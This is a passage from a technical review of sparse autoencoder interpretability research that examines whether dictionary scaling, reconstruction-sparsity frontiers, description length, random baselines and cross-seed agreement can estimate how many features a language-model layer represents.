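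Not every additional latent corresponds to an additional feature. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones, an example of feature splitting. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest. A count of live latents therefore includes both newly covered concepts and finer divisions of old ones.

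### Features that take up many latents

Some features have more than one dimension. Language models represent the days of the week around a circle, for example, and researchers call a curved set of points like this a feature manifold. Four latents, one for each direction along the two axes of the circle's plane, can rebuild every point on it, but most points need two of them active at once. With dozens of latents, each pointing at a short arc, an SAE can rebuild points with fewer or weaker activations. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents and levelled off only after dozens.

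That breaks the rule of one latent per feature. Suppose that the loss on a feature with $m$ latents is $m^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means that it falls slowly. The SAE has to divide $D$ latents among the features to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,m_i^{-\beta}, \qquad \sum_i m_i = D$$

At the best division, one more latent would help every covered feature equally, which means that $p_i\,m_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for all of them. With the frequencies from before,

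$$m_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, additional latents go mostly to new features, so the number of features found grows in proportion to $D$ and the error falls as $D^{-\alpha}$, as in the simple model. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the common features keep absorbing latents, so the number found grows only as $D^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ and the error falls as $D^{-\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only 25 times as many features. The width exponent in this case reflects the shape of the manifolds, not how rare the features are.

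In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single manifold took up most of the dictionary. The manifold was the most common feature in the layer, the others were simple on/off features, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A calculation with $\beta = 0.05$ gives about the same result. Once the manifold has 97 million latents, adding another reduces the loss by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ times the manifold's frequency. The three-millionth feature is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ times as frequent as the manifold, so giving it a latent reduces the loss by about the same amount.

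This was a simulation of the best possible allocation. Michaud and colleagues found reasons to doubt that real SAEs behave this way, though they leave the question open. Their SAEs could use more than 10,000 latents on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, where every point has the same length. At six to eight dimensions, the measured $\beta$ was about 0.05. But when the length varied too, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They regard varying length as more realistic because features are active with different strengths, and call this probably the strongest argument against runaway accumulation. They also looked for crowding in *Gemma Scope* SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour, but few did.

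Later evidence from a real model is less reassuring. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. A small group of latents spanning the right subspace would have been enough for each, but the SAEs used more latents than the manifold's dimensions required, in a mixture of shared latents and latents for narrow ranges of values. Several latents can therefore belong to one feature, although the accumulation was less extreme than in the simulation.

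### What is left in the error

The remaining error affects the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 made predictions only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. A larger dictionary would fix this if all of the error came from missing features.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the SAE error could come from missing features. For each SAE, they found the linear map that best predicts the error vector from the original activation. They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. A missing feature should produce mostly linear error, because it contributes its value times its direction, and a linear map can recover that contribution from the activation if other features don't interfere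 much.

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and less for larger dictionaries. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with $k$ held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew by more than a factor of ten, so all of the improvement came from the linear part. Engels and colleagues infer that the features still missing are in the linear part. They also extrapolated the total error, and it levelled off above the nonlinear error. If both trends continue, the error at an ordinary dictionary size has three components: missing features that a larger dictionary would capture, linear error that would remain at any dictionary size, and nonlinear error.

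To test whether the split is meaningful, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the predicted direction but small. They got clearer evidence by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents. This cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder probably isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error.

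Nonlinear error may still contain features, for two reasons. First, at the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, it did shrink somewhat as the dictionary grew, although they had too few SAEs there to be sure. Second, superposition causes part of a missing feature to count as nonlinear error. In the earlier example of two features stored in one number, a linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance. If an SAE learned one feature and missed the other, half of the missing feature's variance would count as nonlinear error.

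Curvature could also cause an error floor, since Zaher and colleagues found that SAEs left more error on more strongly curved synthetic manifolds. A floor could therefore come from noise, curvature or linear structure that SAEs fail to learn, and its height doesn't measure how many features the layer represents.

### From a curve to a number

Suppose that the frequency-ordered model is right and that there is also a real floor, $B_0$, with nothing to do with missing features. The error is then

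$$B_0 + A\left(D^{-\alpha} - M^{-\alpha}\right) = \left(B_0 - A\,M^{-\alpha}\right) + A\,D^{-\alpha}$$

This has exactly the same form as the GPT-4 scaling law. The fitted constant is $B_0 - A\,M^{-\alpha}$, which combines the real floor with the effect of a finite number of features, and data from dictionaries smaller than $M$ cannot separate the two. The table uses the GPT-4 constants at $k = 50$ to show the real floor implied by each value of $M$.

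| Number of features, $M$ | Real floor, $B_0$ |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.28 |
| 1 billion | 0.23 |
| 1 trillion | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.19 |

All four rows predict the same error at every dictionary size below ten million and differ only in where the curve stops falling. Choosing between them would require knowing the real error floor independently or training a dictionary large enough that the error stops falling.

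Even if the real floor were known to be zero, an estimate of $M$ would depend heavily on $\alpha$. If the error at $D = 100{,}000$ were 10% below a pure power law, the estimate would be 10 million features for an $\alpha$ of 0.5, about 36 billion for 0.18, and $2 \times 10^{19}$ for 0.07. All three values of $\alpha$ are within the range that people have suggested. Michaud and colleagues mention 0.07 and 0.34, which they borrow speculatively from the scaling laws of language models. They also plotted how often *Gemma Scope* latents fire against their rank, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took these to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, which gives an $\alpha$ of −0.43 and −0.26. With a negative $\alpha$, the total frequency of the features has no limit as the list grows, and the simple power law for the error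 no longer follows.

The measured exponent also depends on the SAE, so it doesn't reflect only the frequencies of a layer's features. In the GPT-4 fit, it rises from 0.16 at $k = 32$ to 0.28 at $k = 512$. Gao and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs have steeper curves than the older ReLU SAEs at the same number of active latents.

An error curve could go flat long before the dictionary had a latent for every feature. One cause is bad training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in some of Gao and colleagues' SAEs died, and the error was substantially worse. Another cause is a large $k$. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, 4,608 latents can rebuild every activation perfectly if up to 2,304 may be active, with one latent for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis. The curve would then reach zero at 4,608 latents however many features the layer had.

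The error can also keep falling after every feature has a latent. If $k$ is limited, then on some tokens a new latent for French recipes can replace the separate latents for French and for recipes, which frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. Gao and colleagues describe the general problem as a looser information bottleneck. With a larger dictionary, the choice of which latents to activate carries more information. Going from 16,384 latents to 16.8 million adds 10 bits for each active latent, or 500 bits at $k = 50$, and an SAE can use these bits to reduce error without learning any new features.

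The remaining assumption is that an SAE with low error has found the features. Researchers can test this with synthetic activations, where they know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on activations built from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had exactly the right dictionary size, 3,200 latents, and the correct number active. Three common types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. However, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one setting.

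An SAE can also reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly without finding all the true features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic features that tended to occur together. Reconstruction was almost perfect, yet no SAE recovered the full set of features. The best match between a learned direction and a true one typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery, and the SAEs activated about ten times too many latents.

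A dictionary with a lower error curve can even match the true features less well. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including features that depend on one another and a wide range of feature frequencies. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reached lower error by exploiting overlaps between features without learning the features themselves.

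For these reasons, it is risky to infer a difference in $M$ from a difference between two curves. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error at $k = 32$. This could be because the larger models represent more features, have more features active at once, or have a larger share of rare features.

In the frequency-ordered model, a modest change in the last of these, how common the features are, can affect the error far more than a thousandfold change in how many there are. If two layers have a million features each, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other, SAEs with 10,000 latents leave 0.7% and 9% of the variance unexplained, respectively. Increasing the second layer's features to a billion, with $\alpha$ still at 0.2, raises its unexplained share only from 9% to 13%.

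## Trading reconstruction against sparsity

The error curves in the previous section hold $k$ fixed while the dictionary grows. Holding $D$ fixed and varying $k$ gives the reconstruction-sparsity frontier, which is the lowest error that any SAE with $D$ latents can reach at each level of sparsity:

$$E^*(D,k) = \min_{\text{SAEs with } D \text{ latents and L0} \,\le\, k} \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

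Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) defines it the other way round, as the smallest L0 that keeps the error within a given limit.

Papers that propose new SAE designs usually plot this frontier and treat a lower curve as a better SAE. The frontier is less helpful for counting features, because the same activations can be described equally accurately with very different numbers of latents.

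### Tracing the frontier

Nobody can compute the minimum directly, so researchers train a series of SAEs and plot each one's error against its L0. This curve is an upper bound on the true frontier, since better training might lower it. Researchers set $k$ directly with TopK, but with a sparsity penalty, $k$ depends on the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ in a way that is hard to predict. For their synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a controller that adjusts $\lambda$ during training until L0 reaches a target.

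Matching L0 matters because extra active latents can make up for a smaller dictionary. The GPT-4 scaling law gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 latents with $k = 32$ and 0.43 for 16,384 latents with $k = 128$. Judged by error alone, the two dictionaries seem about equally good, although the first is eight times larger.

### One set of activations, three counts

Suppose every token has one of ten languages, one of ten topics and one of ten tones, in any combination. The layer represents each of these 30 properties with its own direction, at right angles to the others, and adds up the directions of the three that apply. Each property is either present at full strength or absent.

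With $k = 3$, an SAE needs 30 latents to reconstruct every activation exactly. With $k = 2$, it can use 100 latents for the pairs of language and topic and 10 for the tones, or 110 in total. With $k = 1$, it needs a latent for each of the 1,000 combinations. All three dictionaries have zero error, so a researcher who equated the number of features with the smallest dictionary size that gives zero error would get 30, 110 or 1,000, depending on $k$. The layer has 30 features by construction, but the researcher can't determine this from the activations without a rule for choosing among the dictionaries.

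### Choosing by description length

One such rule is to prefer the shortest description. Imagine sending a layer's activations to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. For each token, the message lists which latents are active and gives their values. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, bound its length in bits by

$$\text{DL} \lesssim k\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

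where $B$ is the number of bits per value and $\log_2 D$ is the cost of naming one latent. A larger dictionary lowers $k$ but makes each name longer, so the best size can be somewhere in between.

They apply the formula to a public SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With $k = 65$, $D = 25{,}000$ and $B = 7$, it gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 coordinates at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. The formula gives 2,006 bits for this case, but the paper reports 13,993 because it multiplies $B$ by $\log_2 D$ instead of adding them. The SAE has the shortest description of the three, but it is the only one that loses information, as it explains only 93% of the variance.

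Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The SAE that gave the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Latents in larger, sparser SAEs looked like whole digits from the dataset, while those in smaller, denser ones represented small fragments. They add that earlier researchers had seen a related entropy measure jump at the correct number of features in synthetic data.

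The rule can also limit feature splitting. Suppose two on/off features are each active on 10% of tokens. An SAE can give each its own latent, or it can use three latents that are never active together: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both. The three-latent version always has a lower L0. If the features are independent, though, it takes 0.954 bits per token against 0.938 for the two-latent version, so minimising description length selects two latents. It selects three once the correlation between the features exceeds about 0.16.

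All of these comparisons need SAEs with about the same error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, object that the rule therefore can't choose $k$ for a given $D$, because changing $k$ changes the error. One remedy is to also count the bits needed to correct the error. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) adds four quantities: the bits that identify the active units, the bits for their values, the bits that correct the remaining error to a chosen accuracy, and the bits for the dictionary divided by the number of tokens it encodes.

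This calculation uses two invented dictionaries on a layer of width $n = 768$. Specifying $k$ of $D$ latents takes $\log_2\binom{D}{k}$ bits, which is less than $k \log_2 D$ because their order doesn't matter. If the remaining error is Gaussian and equally large in every dimension, reducing it from $E$ to $\delta$ takes $\frac{n}{2}\log_2(E/\delta)$ bits.

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
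|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size, $D$ | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| Active latents, $k$ | 64 | 32 |
| Reconstruction error, $E$ | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Bits to name the active latents | 600 | 522 |
| Bits for their values, at 7 each | 448 | 224 |
| Bits to reduce the error to 0.10 | 384 | 437 |
| Total bits per token | 1,432 | 1,183 |

The larger dictionary saves 249 bits per token despite its higher error. If its error were above about 0.34, the smaller one would need fewer bits. The dictionaries also have to be sent, and at 8 bits per coordinate the larger one takes an extra 6.3 billion bits. Its savings make up for this only after about 25 million tokens. The rule therefore gives 16,384 latents for a sample of text smaller than that and a million for a larger one, even though the network is the same. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026)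 adds a similar penalty to training for every dictionary entry that is ever active.

The choice also depends on the code. In the example with languages, topics and tones, naming 3 latents out of 30 takes 12.0 bits and naming 1 out of 1,000 takes 10.0. With enough tokens, this difference outweighs the extra bits needed to describe the larger dictionary, and the rule selects 1,000 latents instead of the 30 that the layer really has. A code that used the fact that every token has exactly one language, one topic and one tone would need only 10.0 bits with the 30 latents, and the rule would then select the smaller dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues similarly point out that a code can use hierarchies. Since every bird is an animal, it can skip the "bird" latent whenever "animal" is off.

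The count also depends on the unit. *Structuring Sparsity* uses blocks of several directions that switch on together, which suit features with more than one dimension. Counting blocks would give a smaller number than counting directions. On activations from DINOv3, an image model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions than ordinary latents at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. The accuracy target was based on downstream tasks. Image classification hardly suffered until the error reached about 20%, whereas depth estimation needed an error of about 10% or less.

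All of this assumes that the shortest description of the activations matches the way the network uses them. The allowed descriptions have to be restricted, because otherwise the shortest might be the text itself, at under 16 bits per GPT-2 token, with the receiver running the network to get the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule this out by requiring an explanation to be a sum of parts that a person can understand separately. That is a sensible requirement for explanations used in interpretability, but the network itself may not satisfy it.

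### What happens when k is wrong

Many papers treat $k$ as a free choice, where a smaller value gives a simpler explanation but more error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that $k$ has a correct value, and that an SAE with a different value learns the wrong directions.

A case adapted from their proof shows why. Suppose one feature is active alone on 40% of tokens and together with a second feature on another 40%. Each feature has value 1 when active, and their directions are at right angles. An SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time. If its latents match the features, it misses one of them whenever both are active, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two features, the error is zero. An SAE trained to minimise error will therefore learn the mixed direction.

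They saw the same thing in a larger test with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, where 11 features were active on average. At $k = 11$, the SAE learned the true features. At $k = 5$, every latent mixed features, but the error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions and the same $k$. Someone choosing by the frontier would have rejected the correct dictionary. At $k = 18$, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

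The damage from a low $k$ was also harder to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with $k$ too high and lowered it to 11, the SAE ended up with the correct features. When they started with $k$ too low and raised it, many latents stayed wrong.

Mencattini and colleagues work out the cost of a correct dictionary for a simple case in which all features are on or off and at right angles. If every latent stands for one feature, each active latent removes exactly one unit of squared error, so

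$$\text{L0} + \text{error} = \text{average number of active features}$$

With 11 features active on average, a correct SAE limited to 5 active latents leaves an error of at least 6. Any SAE that does better must mix features. They prove that when the best SAE at a given $k$ mixes features, an SAE with a separate latent for each feature needs a larger $k$ to match its error. The equation depends on the features being at right angles to each other, so it doesn't hold exactly in superposition.

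In a real network, nobody knows the correct $k$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents in the dictionary. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so the average similarity should be lowest near the correct $k$, as it was in their toy models. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both, the similarity rose sharply once $k$ fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can predict a labelled property of the text, also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs have a $k$ below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think is too low.

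For Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of larger $k$, so the test can rule out values that are much too low but can't identify the right one. There may be no single right value, since at $k = 750$ on Gemma's layer 12, some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an SAE that sets $k$ separately for each input, using a probe that estimates how complex the text is.

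The correct $k$ also depends on $D$, so the two have to be chosen together. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best $k$ was about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. The choice of $k$ also complicates comparisons between layers, because a single $k$ for the whole network could be about right at one depth and too low at another.

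### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether measures other than low error show that an SAE found real features. They compared ordinary SAEs with baselines whose training was restricted. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's directions stayed at theirs, and training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

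The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average $k$ over a batch of tokens, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with $D = 73{,}728$ and $k = 160$. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent predicts a property of the text, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

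| | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also had a language model describe 200 latents from each SAE and use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed near its random start. Results were similar on layer 19 and on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that good scores on these measures therefore can't show that the features are real.

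The baselines did not match the trained SAEs on reconstruction. The SAE that stayed near its random start left 21.5% of the variance unexplained, 45% more than the trained one's 14.8%. With three training runs per SAE, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across layers and models. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. So the trained SAEs learned something that the baselines didn't, though the usual measures detect it unreliably.

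The baselines are also less random than they sound. With the decoder frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and with the encoder frozen, the decoder can still learn. The frozen decoder in the table also started from random directions with the same covariance as real activations. In the third baseline, a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough for a latent to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a latent has essentially no chance of aligning closely with any given feature, but it can still respond to the feature much more than to others.

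A stricter limit of 0.95 partly addresses this objection. Variance explained fell to 0.691, but probing accuracy was still 0.637 and the editing score was still 0.681. The frozen encoder's results are harder to dismiss. Random directions determine what activates its latents, yet about 30% of them had descriptions that predicted their activity more than 70% of the time. With tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a given concept by chance.

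Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. Other work also finds the measures weak. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and recommended dropping two of them. One version of sparse probing was the most reliable test, but even it was poor at separating variants of the same SAE design.

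### Random networks

Another control trains SAEs as usual, but on a randomised network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the SAEs had 64 latents per dimension and $k = 32$. The researchers compared each trained model with its state before training and with two copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One copy kept the trained token embeddings. As a further control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with fresh noise at every occurrence of a token.

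For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, then judged whether markings on a text correctly showed where each latent was active. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, while the noise control scored near chance. Trained and random networks were also much closer to each other in variance explained than either was to the control. The gap in description scores between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew.

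Latents found in a random network may still belong in a feature count, depending on how $M$ is defined. The network still receives real text, and each word produces a consistent pattern, so an SAE that finds a latent for "trainers" has found something the layer encodes, though not something the network learned. Such latents should count if $M$ includes every property a layer encodes, but not if it includes only what training produced. Neither reconstruction nor description scores can be used to distinguish latents for learned properties from latents for unlearned ones.

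A random network can also make activations look sparse. Heap and colleagues generated synthetic data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, along with Gaussian data that had no such features. SAEs reached a much better frontier on the sparse data, but after both datasets passed through a small random network, the frontiers were nearly the same. A good frontier therefore doesn't show that the original data contained sparse features.

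One measure did separate trained networks from random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took its strongest activations and computed the entropy of their distribution over tokens. A latent that responds to a single word has low entropy. In random networks the entropy stayed low at every depth, whereas in trained networks it rose in later layers, and some latents responded to many different words but still had accurate descriptions. The noise control also had high entropy, so the measure is informative only alongside the description scores. It is also only a rough proxy for abstractness, as they acknowledge. They claim only that average scores don't show what trained networks learn, not that SAEs miss it.

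### Testing latents against knockoffs

These controls evaluate a whole dictionary, whereas Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tests individual latents with a statistical method that limits the share of false discoveries. With 32,768 latents, many will correlate with any label by chance. The method gives each latent a knockoff, a synthetic variable with the same pattern of correlations but no information about the label beyond what the real latents carry.

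Enkhbayar took an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. A classifier then predicted whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative, using the latents and their knockoffs together. Each latent's score $W$ is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A latent with no real connection to the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The threshold $t$ is the smallest that satisfies

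$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

At $t = 0.158$, 129 latents passed. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than 10% of them should be false discoveries on average.

The test can't support Enkhbayar's description of the other 383 latents as noise or spurious correlations. A latent for French or computer code would fail a test about sentiment but could still be a good feature. A latent can also pass by predicting sentiment even if the network doesn't use it, as Enkhbayar accepts. The 10% guarantee relies on a Gaussian model of the latents' values, which is a poor fit for sparse latents that are zero on most inputs. The method can estimate how many of a dictionary's most active latents carry information about one chosen label. Extending it to estimate $M$ would require a list of labels for everything the layer represents, which is what researchers train SAEs to find.

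## Features that recur across separately trained dictionaries

If a layer represents a definite list of features, SAEs trained separately on its activations should keep finding the same ones. The random seed, training text or dictionary size might affect which features an SAE finds, but shouldn't affect which features the layer represents. Researchers could then estimate $M$ by counting the latents that recur across SAEs.

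Many latents recur across separately trained SAEs, but how many depends so much on the training and comparison methods that agreement between dictionaries is a poor basis for counting the features in a layer.

### Measuring agreement

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing up latents that point in similar directions. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the directions in dictionaries $A$ and $B$, each of length 1. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) takes each latent's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary and averages the similarities:

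$$\text{MMCS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{D_A}\sum_{i=1}^{D_A} \max_j\,(a_i \cdot b_j)$$

Under this measure, several latents can share one neighbour. One-to-one matching instead gives each latent a different partner, and the Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose $A$ contains (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while $B$ contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). $A$'s latents have similarities of 1, 0.8 and 1 to their nearest neighbours in $B$, so the MMCS is 0.93. But the first two latents share a neighbour, so one-to-one matching has to pair the second with (0, 1, 0), at a similarity of 0.6, and the average falls to 0.87. MMCS also depends on the direction of comparison, and from $B$ to $A$ it is 0.87.

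Researchers commonly treat two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Bussmann and Leask call this threshold somewhat arbitrary in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. It is far above chance, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But it is also loose, because a latent pointing exactly halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each and would count as a match for either.

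### Recovering a known number of features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic activations with twice as many features as dimensions. The features had random directions, some were more common than others, and their activity was correlated. The SAEs recovered almost all of the features over a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalties, as measured by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) with the true directions. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary also worked.

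The true feature directions in a real network are unknown, so Sharkey and colleagues proposed comparing each dictionary with larger ones. They reasoned that dictionaries agree where they have recovered the true features, because there are many ways to get the features wrong and only one way to get them right. A dictionary with fewer latents than the number of true features, $M$, learns mixtures, or only the most common features, so it agrees less with a larger one. If it has more than $M$, the spare latents are dead or redundant and have no good match. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has exactly $M$ latents, and on the synthetic data it did. Dead latents gave a second signal, because they almost never appeared until a dictionary had more than $M$ latents.

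Neither signal gave a clear answer for the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with a residual stream of width 256. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often had quite different latents. Sharkey and colleagues described these results as very weak evidence for more than 100,000 features. One of them later regretted giving a figure because many people had read too much into it, and also strongly suspected that the SAEs needed more training.

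In *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), the same researchers tried a much smaller model, with a residual stream of width 16 and 64 neurons in each MLP. They also made the synthetic data harder, with 512 features, or eight per dimension. This time the plots for the real and synthetic activations looked much more alike. They estimated, "very, very tentatively", that the third layer's MLP had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per dimension. They also labelled a sample of latents and estimated from it that about 600 were easy to label.

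Counting features is hard even in this small sample. Sharkey and colleagues list 31 latents, of which they marked six as responding, or possibly responding, to unrelated things, and one as possibly dead. Of the rest, one for the words "score" and "upvotes" overlaps in meaning with one for scientific and musical scores, and one for units of distance partly duplicates a latent for units of time or distance. Someone counting features would have to decide which of these to merge.

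### One feature, several latents

The argument for a peak assumes that an SAE has no use for latents beyond the true number. Feature splitting is one such use.

Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and compared the smallest with the next size up. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 879 had a similarity above 0.7 with some latent in the smaller one, and 657 did not. Bussmann and Leask then added the larger SAE's latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. Of the 657 unmatched latents, 628 reduced the reconstruction error, so they supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. But 598 of the 879 matched latents increased the error, because they duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented.

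In a reply to a reader, Bussmann and Leask gave an example of splitting. The 768-latent SAE had one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent SAE had latents for individual days. The direction of the weekday latent was close to the average of the individual-day directions.

They also stitched the dictionaries together, starting with the smallest and keeping only latents with no match in the smaller ones. This procedure kept about 40,000 of the 97,536 latents in the seven smaller dictionaries. That number depends on the 0.7 threshold and kept growing as they added larger dictionaries, so it can't be taken as a count of distinct features.

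A dictionary can also have the right number of latents but the wrong features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in a *Gemma Scope* SAE that responds to most tokens beginning with S, but not to "short". A second latent responds to "short", and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. This arrangement, which they call absorption, means the SAE needs only one active latent for the word instead of two. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the second latent, deleting that latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

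A toy experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions reproduced the effect. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, one latent represented the first feature without the second, and another pointed along the sum of the two. The latent for the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the second feature, which it replaces, so it would just pass the usual threshold. The sparsity penalty favors this mistake whatever the random seed, so separately trained SAEs could all make it.

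Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it. So when features form hierarchies, separately trained dictionaries can agree without being correct.

### Different seeds, different latents

The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights and should have nothing to do with the network's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP in Pythia 160M, using different seeds but the same data in the same order. They matched latents one to one, first by decoder direction and then by encoder direction, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama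 3 8B, 30% were.

With nine SAEs trained from different seeds on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share was falling slowly as SAEs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which texts would activate it.

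Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell when they increased either the dictionary size or $k$, and rose with longer training. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

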